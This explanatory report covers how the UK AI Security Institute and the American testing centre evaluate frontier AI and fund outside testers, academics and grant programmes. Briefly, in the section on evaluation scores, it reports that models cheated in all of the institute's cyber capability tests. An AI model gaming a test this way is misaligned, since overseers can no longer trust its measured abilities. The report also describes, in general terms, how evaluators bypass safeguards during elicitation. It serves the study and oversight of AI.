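# How governments build a wider community of AI safety testers: academics, company evaluators and independent assessment

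## Who tests frontier AI systems, and what does a government testing body do?

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A handful of mostly American companies build them. A single system can write software, explain a scientific paper and carry on a conversation. This breadth also worries governments, because a model that can help a company find weak points in its computer network could also help an intruder break in.

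Developers cannot tell everything a model can do from its design. They train it on very large amounts of data and then learn what it can do mostly by trying it. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a system from helping with harmful requests or taking harmful actions, such as training that teaches a model to refuse or a filter that checks its answers before they reach the user.

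The companies that build frontier AI systems run most of the evaluations of them. Some governments have also run evaluations since 2023, and the UK was the first to set up a permanent body to do so. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The American counterpart, a much smaller centre in the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice in two years.

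### How an evaluation works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on four main kinds of evaluation, described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The quickest is the automated question set. Evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by subject experts. Experts also mark answers by hand to check the second model's marking. One example, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, is RealityTest (June 2026), which tests in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Question sets are cheap to run across many subjects, but they don't closely resemble ordinary use, and AISI advises against drawing strong claims from them alone.

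Agent tasks test what a model does when it can act. Evaluators wrap the model in scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, a procedure for prompting it and a way to recover from errors, then give it a job with many steps. In AISI's cyber tests, the model often has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score automatically. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used flight booking to explain a weakness of older methods, which checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent that first bought the wrong ticket, abandoned it and then booked the right one would pass, so evaluators have to read the whole sequence of steps to catch the mistake.

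In expert red teaming, subject experts interact with a model to probe its abilities and safeguards. They may work through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as AISI's example "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. This method gives a much richer picture than a question set does, but it takes more expert time, so red teams cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once.

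Human uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do a task, by comparing a group that uses AI with one that uses existing tools such as internet search. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, compared these studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates as typical participants. AISI examined a similar question about harmless work in a February 2026 pilot study of how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common workplace tasks. When the concern is a weapon or a cyberattack, researchers need a stand-in task that is safe to perform but still informative about the dangerous one. The studies are slow, and no testing body could run one for every risk. Their main use is to show how capable a model must be to make a difference to a person's performance. Testers can then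 use quicker tests to check whether models have reached that level.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to run these methods in order of the effort they require. Automated tests would come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, evaluators would spend another week or two on manual work and some red teaming. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. AISI described this as an ideal it was still working towards, and it did not know how well results from the automated tests predict results from the more intensive ones. This matters because a model that wrongly looks harmless in the automated tests would never reach the later stages.

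A model may score poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. Drawing out the most a system can do is called elicitation. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, add tools, give the model further training on the subject, and look for ways past its safeguards. They need to get past the safeguards because a refusal to answer a chemistry question doesn't reveal how much chemistry the model knows. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, alongside the version that the public will use. They measure the underlying ability with the helpful-only model, then test how well the public version's safeguards contain it.

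Scores can also come out too high. Tuning prompts on the same tasks later used for the test inflates a model's score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Limits on computing can instead make scores too low. AISI found around the same time that raising the usual limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. The institute wrote in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that its tests drew out everything a determined user might get from a model, and nothing it has published since suggests that it has solved the problem.

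### Four groups of testers

In-house evaluators work for an AI company and test its systems. They can examine a model while it is still in training, they know which safeguards the company intends to add, and they have usually spent more time with the model than anyone else. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes much of this work as aiming to find out whether a model could raise risks to public safety, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Many companies tie the results to written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions.

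Academics bring their disciplines' methods and can pursue questions that no company or ministry has an interest in asking. A psychologist, for example, may notice how a chatbot shifts people's beliefs, while an engineer would only measure whether its answers were correct. AISI recruits from universities partly for this reason. One of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, leads a laboratory at Oxford that studies how people process information.

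Independent organisations, such as the non-profit METR and the British firm Apollo Research, test systems they did not build. Because they can work with several developers, they can apply the same standard to rival systems, which a company's own staff can seldom do before release. But they need the developers' consent, and the Associated Press observed that companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

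To judge whether a model would help a hostile group build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know what such groups already have and where they get stuck. Much of that information is classified, but government testing bodies have access to it. For this reason, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) concluded that only governments can run national security evaluations. It also argued for a public tester because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and nobody outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

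### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to AISI

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team of technical specialists that the government set up inside the state in 2023. That November, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In his progress report *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then the institute, writes that nine leading AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and that ministers turned the Taskforce into AISI, a longer-term body with a larger mission. By February 2024, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing a system before its public release.

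The founding paper gave the institute three functions, which were to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive basic research on AI safety, and help information move between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It said the institute would work with outside organisations from the start. Hogarth's report named Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse among more than 20 partners helping to build the tests. He wanted the institute to be a hub, "galvanising safety work in companies and academia".

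By its first anniversary the institute had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung divided its work into three lines, slightly different from the founding list. The first was testing and the science behind it. The second was to "galvanise" research by other people through grants, bounties for new tests, and Inspect, the software that AISI built to run its evaluations and then gave away. The third was to work with other governments and with companies on common standards. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. AISI was helping to work out the levels of ability at which those risks become unacceptable without protection.

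The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials. It still tests for more than attacks and weapons. Its current research areas include whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, how people can keep control of them if they don't, and how the systems influence what people believe.

### The American centre and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The name changed again in the autumn of 2026, after an executive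 order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explained. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most writing about it, including its own assessments, uses the name CAISI.

Its remit overlaps with AISI's but focuses more on commercial and national interests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is AI companies' main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors. It is also supposed to guard American technology against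 burdensome regulation abroad, a duty with no equivalent in AISI's published remit.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials then had the announcement taken down and in June told the centre to stop issuing public reports on models, though it continued testing internally.

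The halt has not been complete. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and in July AISI and the centre published a joint assessment of another model, Kimi K3. But the centre's position remains unsettled. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to a White House office. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to that office.

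### What AISI and CAISI cannot or will not do

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. AISI is not a regulator and would need legislation to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The government announced a plan in 2024 to put the institute on a statutory footing, but two years later the institute is still a directorate of its department and works by voluntary agreement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute disclaimed any wish to "mandate requirements" for developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

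Events in September 2026 showed how much AISI's testing depends on goodwill. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it, according to a letter from AISI's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country which relies on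 other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI does not certify models as safe. Its founders ruled this out in 2023, along with any responsibility for decisions to release a model, and Ilott and Leung repeated that its tests are not "government safety certificates". This is partly because an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. AISI judged the science "too nascent" to support confident assurances. A company that mentions AISI's testing when it launches a product can truthfully claim that government scientists examined the model, but not that they approved it.

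AISI does not publish every result. An attacker could use some findings to get past a model's safeguards, and others contain commercial secrets or information about threats to national security. So when AISI has published nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model and kept the findings private or never had access.

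## Why would a government pay for testers outside its own walls?

To expand AI testing, AISI has hired more testers and also funds universities, non-profits and firms. In 2024 Ilott and Leung described the aim of that funding as "orders of magnitude more research by others".

The AI Security Institute had listed the benefits of independent evaluation a month earlier. Outside testers can check what companies claim about their models, and the public has more reason to believe a tester with nothing to gain. Outside testers can also tell developers about weaknesses that the developers' own tests missed. The science of evaluation improves as more groups try different approaches, and governments learn what the technology can do, which helps them prepare. AISI said any independent tester could provide these benefits. It listed only one more that was exclusive to state bodies, the use of national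 security expertise. By its account, much of the work doesn't have to happen inside government. But AISI is itself an evaluator arguing for evaluation, and some of its reasons are stronger than others.

### How much a second tester adds

AI evaluation is a young science. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave its lack of rigour as one reason why policymakers should draw on many kinds of evidence. Laboratories that crash-test cars can follow a settled procedure, so a second laboratory will mostly confirm what the first found. With no such procedure, AI evaluators each have to decide which tasks to set, which tools to give the model and how long to let it run, so a second team that decides differently may find something the first could not.

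Some invented numbers show how much this is worth. Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each of two testers has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the testers tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each tester's chance of missing the capability, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two testers always miss the same things. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. That is lower than the 30% risk with one tester, but well above the 9% risk if the two testers' errors were unrelated. At ρ = 1, the second tester does not reduce the risk at all.

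A weaker tester can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the second tester misses the capability half the time, but for reasons unrelated to the first tester's. Both then miss it 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5), compared with 19.5% for two stronger testers with correlated errors. Adding testers helps most when they differ in method and background, so a government that already employs machine-learning engineers may gain more from funding a psychologist than from funding more engineers.

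Testers who share an outlook are likely to miss the same problems, and sharing tools can have the same effect. If every group runs its tests in AISI's free software with the same compute limit, they may all underrate an agent that needs more compute to perform well. A funder would have to guess at ρ from how the testers work.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each tester wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, two testers with unrelated errors will produce at least one false report 19% of the time. The government's own experts then have to work out which report is right, so outside testers add to their work as well as reducing it.

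### Expertise that no single staff holds

Building one test can take several kinds of specialist. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a test for whether a model would help a novice to engineer a harmful pathogen. That test could require biologists to write the questions, people who are good at prompting models, others who can get around safeguards, and someone with access to classified data on existing pathogens. A test about misinformation would need a different team.

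People outside both companies and ministries often know more about AI's effects on society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) concluded that third parties, including governments, civic groups and organisations that represent users, are often best placed to evaluate these effects. Knowledge of languages also matters. In a 2025 joint exercise by several governments' testing bodies, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili.

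The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) says the grants, which pay for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, were partly meant to fund groups that the institute barely knew about or had underestimated. An open call can attract such groups without the institute having to know which skills to advertise for, as it would when recruiting.

Still, a government that needs a virologist for six months can hire one on contract, so the need for expertise doesn't by itself justify grants that let outsiders choose their own questions. It isn't always a reason to prefer outsiders, either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some developers claim to evaluate their own models more successfully than others can, for example because they know how to prompt the models.

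### Tests and tools as public goods

A public good is something that many people can use without using it up, and that its maker cannot easily charge them all for. A freely available test of an AI model's hacking ability is close to a public good. The company that pays for the test gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals, universities and governments can use it too. Left to themselves, companies will therefore spend less on such tests than the tests are worth to everyone.

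According to Ilott and Leung, by late 2024 other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and AISI was releasing dozens of tests to run in it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. Researchers who receive AISI's systemic safety grants keep the rights to their work, but they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and must release any software under an open-source licence.

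The argument has limits. Companies do give some evaluation tools away, so the problem is too little funding rather than none. Published tests also become less reliable over time, because developers train their models on text from the web. A model that has already seen the answers will get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Testers therefore need private tests too, which a government can pay for but cannot share with everyone.

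### Checks by people without a stake

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that a company has a conflict of interest when it builds, runs or interprets tests of its own product, especially if regulators will use the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select, since governments test models too.

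Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. A firm that depends on contracts from AI companies has a reason to keep those companies happy. Public grants can free it from that dependence, although it will then depend on the government instead.

Money alone does not make a tester independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and the three published joint exercises of the international network of government testing bodies. They looked at who designed each evaluation and who controlled its computing, data, funding and access to models. Projects that controlled the design but not those resources were at most partly independent. In the joint exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it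 running a model.

If one institute runs the models and several others write tasks for it, a mistake in how it sets up the models can spoil everyone's results. A government that wants a second opinion has to fund people who can run and repeat the whole evaluation themselves. Many evaluators cannot do this now. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

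### What survives when one body falters

Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government testing body could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrinks. Such a body can weaken quickly, as the American centre did. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking about the halt to the centre's public reports. A university laboratory with its own funding could have kept publishing during the halt.

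AISI has had the opposite problem. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest another £120 million in the institute, a month after reports that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. More money can't make up for missing models, and a wider British community wouldn't have helped much either, because a government that keeps unreleased models from AISI is unlikely to let British universities have them. Outside groups can still test models once they are on sale, and they maintain skills that a government can call on later.

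They can do this only if they don't all depend on the same budget. The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. AISI supports it alongside other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. This research community would be more likely to survive a cut to AISI's budget than one that AISI funded alone. But some of the money comes from industry, which makes the fund somewhat less independent.

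### Four ways to get a test built

Few of these reasons help a government decide how to pay outsiders. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements, the first of which uses no outsiders. A government testing body can build a test from start to finish, perhaps with help from weapons experts elsewhere in government. This protects secrets and keeps AI companies at a distance, but it is expensive and doesn't help anyone else learn to build tests.

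A government can also hire contractors to build a test jointly with its staff. This gives it specialist skills and lets it oversee the work closely and still use classified information, but coordinating the two teams takes time and money.

A third option is to give outside groups grants and let them work independently. They can repeat one another's work and try methods that officials might consider too risky. But the government sees less of how they build their tests, and the groups are less accountable to the public.

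Finally, a government can leave testing to AI companies, through voluntary commitments or a legal duty. The companies have the expertise and access, and the paper describes this route as cost-effective. But each company has an interest in tests that its own models will pass.

AISI uses all four, and other countries combine them differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the companies that build or deploy AI mostly check themselves. Thirty of the legal and policy provisions it examined make a national authority responsible for evaluation, while 23 set up bodies or programmes, such as safety institutes and toolkits, without requiring anyone to do anything. In Canada, according to an expert interviewed for the paper, one body runs academic research programmes and another does government-directed research.

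### Sorting a secret test and an open one

Thurnherr and colleagues also propose criteria for matching a test to a builder. Their abstract counts nine, though the paper sets out eight. Four concern the risk:

- how specialised the necessary knowledge is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how important it is that the builder has a strong incentive to prevent the harm

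The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs
- what the test costs to develop
- what technical skills it takes
- how easily someone else could verify that the test works

To decide who should build a test, a government first rules out anyone without the necessary skills, clearances, access or money. It then weighs how quickly and efficiently each remaining candidate could work against how independent each is, given how much it matters to prevent the harm. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask whether it could tell if the test didn't work, and how long it would take to find out.

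The authors apply this to two tests concerning biological weapons:

| | Detailed instructions for an advanced weapon | Help from unclassified information |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Deep probing of the model and its safeguards | Human uplift study |
| Expertise needed | Highly specialised | Highly specialised |
| Information needed | Possibly classified | Probably unclassified |
| Access to the model | Extensive | No special access |
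| Possible harm | Very large | Very large |
| Who should build it | A government testing body | Several outside groups with funding; perhaps AI companies too, under a legal duty |

Secrecy and access explain why the two tests go to different builders, since the possible harm is very large in both cases. For the second test, the paper recommends several groups partly because a model might help a weapon-maker in many uncertain ways, which is the same reasoning as in the error example. The recommendation could change if the developer planned to publish the model for anyone to download, because users could then retrain it and the testers would need to be able to do the same.

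The method's criteria have no weights, so it doesn't settle what to do when, for example, the fastest builder is also the least independent. The paper acknowledges that its framework is not detailed enough to make every decision. Its authors include an AISI researcher and employees of Apollo Research and SecureBio, two organisations that could benefit from the funding it recommends. The sorting is most convincing when a test clearly does or doesn't need classified information.

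### The case against a wide community

Every additional group that learns how a weapon test works could leak the details. Giving more groups access to unreleased models, which companies want to keep from competitors, creates a similar risk. The government can reduce these risks by keeping classified work to itself. Thurnherr and colleagues say that people can develop a large proportion of biological tests without a security clearance, and they suggest that outsiders who need an unreleased model could work on the company's own servers. But unclassified work can still be harmful, because a test-builder who gathers scattered public facts into a well-organised set of questions may produce something dangerous that no classification rule covers.

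Quality also varies. The Stanford brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* scored 24 standard AI tests against 46 criteria and found large differences, even among tests that developers and policymakers widely rely on. Most were strongest in design and weakest in implementation. Governments have responded by issuing guidance and screening grant applications. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, published advice for third-party evaluators on choosing tests, running them and drawing out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications for the systemic safety grants. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI chose 20.

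That selection is strict, but it applies to proposals, and the Stanford scores suggest that most problems arise after the proposal stage. The AI Security Institute's more recent *AISI Challenge Fund* addresses this by normally paying only at the end of a project, once AISI has approved a final report. This lets AISI check the finished work, but it also gives AISI power over researchers who might want to criticise it.

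The objection about money is harder to answer. AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so taxpayers may fairly ask why the companies don't pay for the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that there is a case for making companies bear most of the cost, but they distinguish between paying for a test and controlling it. Through its Challenge Fund, AISI gives academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and asks for research that would not happen without the money. Applicants have an obvious reason to say their research meets this condition, and AISI cannot easily check. It also cannot tell whether a company has dropped a test because the state now funds something similar. A surer approach would be to make companies spend a share of their budget or computing on the science of evaluation, which the Oxford paper suggests as one option, but AISI has no power to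 require this. Thurnherr and colleagues expected public support for newcomers to be useful for two to four years from January 2025, after which governments could concentrate on oversight.

Experts are also scarce. Few people can currently develop good biosecurity evaluations, and AISI already pays less than the private sector. If it funds ten small teams, it may compete with them for the same biologists, and each team may lack a skill that one larger team would have had. Grants help a little, because academics can contribute without leaving their universities and can train new experts, though that takes years. Shared software also saves each group from building its own. But choosing whom to fund takes experts' time too (150 reviewers for 20 projects). While experts remain this scarce, a government will probably do better with a few outside groups that work differently from its own staff than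 with many that work the same way.

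## How does a government body bring academics into safety testing?

AISI brings in academics mainly by paying for their research. It opened three grant programmes between October 2024 and July 2025. It has also offered a bounty for new tests, taken on people who keep their university posts, and assigned staff to mentor researchers on a fellowship. But most of the grant money is for research other than testing, so the programmes have probably added fewer testers than might be expected from their budgets.

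| Programme | Opened | Size of each grant | Total | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | At most £4 million for 20 projects | How society can withstand AI's effects |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million | Misuse, attacks and safeguards |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Making AI systems act as people intend |

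### What each programme buys

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) initially focused on how people could misuse AI models and how models might cause harm by accident. Its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, which announced the first programme, says that the risk also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model. For example, a model that does well in a laboratory can still cause trouble in a hospital whose staff have stopped checking its answers.

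The Systemic grants are seed grants, small sums meant to start a line of research. Researchers had six weeks to apply. The notice for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), promised researchers computing where needed and contact with specialists in AI and in their own sector. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, ran the assessment, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) made the final choice. The 20 winners listed in AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* include a team at the Alan Turing Institute that studies how AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident. Another team, led by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, works on AI in high-hazard industries.

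The Challenge Fund is closer to AISI's own testing. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists it as open from 5 March to 1 August 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the total at £5 million, which would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum. In *Grants*, AISI asked for work on cyberattacks, misuse and ways around safeguards, and told applicants it could use their results in its tests of real models.

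The Alignment Project is much larger, partly because the AI Security Institute (AISI) shares the cost. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners in February 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and other funders joined the coalition at the same time, bringing the total to £27 million.

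OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that a non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers this money and that OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects win. In February AISI described the £27 million as available, but its website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, later described it as awarded. If all of it went to the 60 winners, they received an average of £450,000 each, more than twice the largest Systemic grant.

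A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while a bounty offers a reward for a particular product. The AI Security Institute launched a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations and new agent scaffolding, both of which had to help assess dangerous capabilities. A bounty is a good way to buy a test that the buyer can already describe. It is less suited to open questions, such as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, because nobody can specify the answer in advance.

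### Sharing people instead of money

Some academics work for AISI and a university at once. AISI's predecessor recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge within its first 11 weeks in 2023, and several AISI researchers still list Oxford as a second employer. A joint appointment gives the institute someone who knows the academic literature and can recruit colleagues and students. It also lets academics work on government tests without giving up their academic careers, which may matter more to them than a grant. The institute also has a partnership with Inria, France's national computer science institute.

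Fellowships reach people earlier in their careers. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes a London placement for fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Members of AISI's red team offer to meet each fellow for one to two hours a week, and one suggested topic is how to make test environments more realistic. One mentor, Alexandra Souly, has worked on pre-deployment evaluations. Fellows therefore learn from people who have tested unreleased models, which few universities could offer. But the scheme depends on the spare time of AISI's testers, so it can't grow very large.

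### How much of the money pays for testing

The Alignment Project accounts for about three quarters of the roughly £36 million in the three programmes, and its main purpose is to fix problems. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks for ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them. Some of this research also involves testing. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists the design of benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, among the project's priorities.

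AISI highlighted three of the 60 projects to show their range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. All three could make future systems safer, but none is mainly about testing the frontier systems that companies sell now.

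Similarly, judging by their titles, only four or five of the 20 Systemic grant projects study the behaviour of AI systems directly. One, at Oxford, covers how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer. Another, at King's College London, evaluates how groups of AI agents cooperate. A third, led from Southampton, assesses how well models can work out where someone took a photograph, an ability that could threaten privacy. Most of the others deal with workplaces, courts, hospitals or infrastructure.

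This split may be reasonable, because a test that finds a dangerous model is more useful if someone also knows how to make the model safer, and AISI's job includes research on both. But a government that mainly wants more testers would need to divide the money differently. The Challenge Fund and the bounty are closer to that aim, and the Challenge Fund is less than a fifth the size of the Alignment Project.

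### One grant from call to result

To apply for a grant in the first round of the Alignment Project, academics had to send in an expression of interest, a short outline with a rough budget, between 30 July and 10 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required an academic leading a project to have an employment contract that would last as long as the grant. PhD students could join a project but could lead one only if their university also employed them. Applicants could live in any country, and people without an employer could also apply. The institute offered to find them an organisation to handle the money.

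AISI first checked that applicants were eligible. Its own researchers then assessed the outlines against five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's priorities
- feasibility
- innovation
- actionability, meaning whether anyone could use the results
- the team's capacity to do the work

An application had to pass all five. AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline. It then paired each shortlisted applicant with a research sponsor, an AISI researcher who helped improve the proposal over three or four weeks.

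The sponsor could not sit on the panel that judged the full application, because someone who had helped to write it might favour it. This rule did less to protect the first round, in which AISI's researchers rejected about seven in every eight applications before the independent panel saw any. They gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. An unusual idea that AISI's staff didn't like would probably have failed in this round, although attracting unusual ideas is one of the main reasons for funding outsiders.

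There was also a possible conflict of interest. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the non-profit he founded won a grant. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and in its account of the selection process, the advisory board has no part in choosing winners.

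Before paying a grant, AISI confirmed that the organisation was legally registered, looked at its finances and screened it with Spotlight, a government tool for checking grant applicants. AISI would reject applicants that showed signs of fraud or financial instability. British subsidy law could also exclude businesses that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years.

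A university that won a grant signed a funding agreement whose terms it usually could not negotiate. The grant covered all eligible costs, including salaries, software and a share of office rent, but not lobbying, staff training or equipment the team would mainly use after the project. The AI Security Institute also offered computing from Amazon Web Services "beyond typical academic reach". The sponsor typically held monthly calls with the team. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

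At the end, the team had to submit a final report and its results, which might be a paper, some code or an experiment. Researchers own what they produce, but the funders can use it anywhere without paying and let others do the same. The rules on publication are less clear, because AISI said it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money. It advised researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but a researcher choosing between this fund and an ordinary research grant would want to know the rules before starting.

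### A joint study of persuasion

Joint research can test a model in ways that a government's engineers might not have thought of. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered each one, recording their plans in advance so that they could not later change the analysis to get a more striking result.

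In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, after which they rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

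| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

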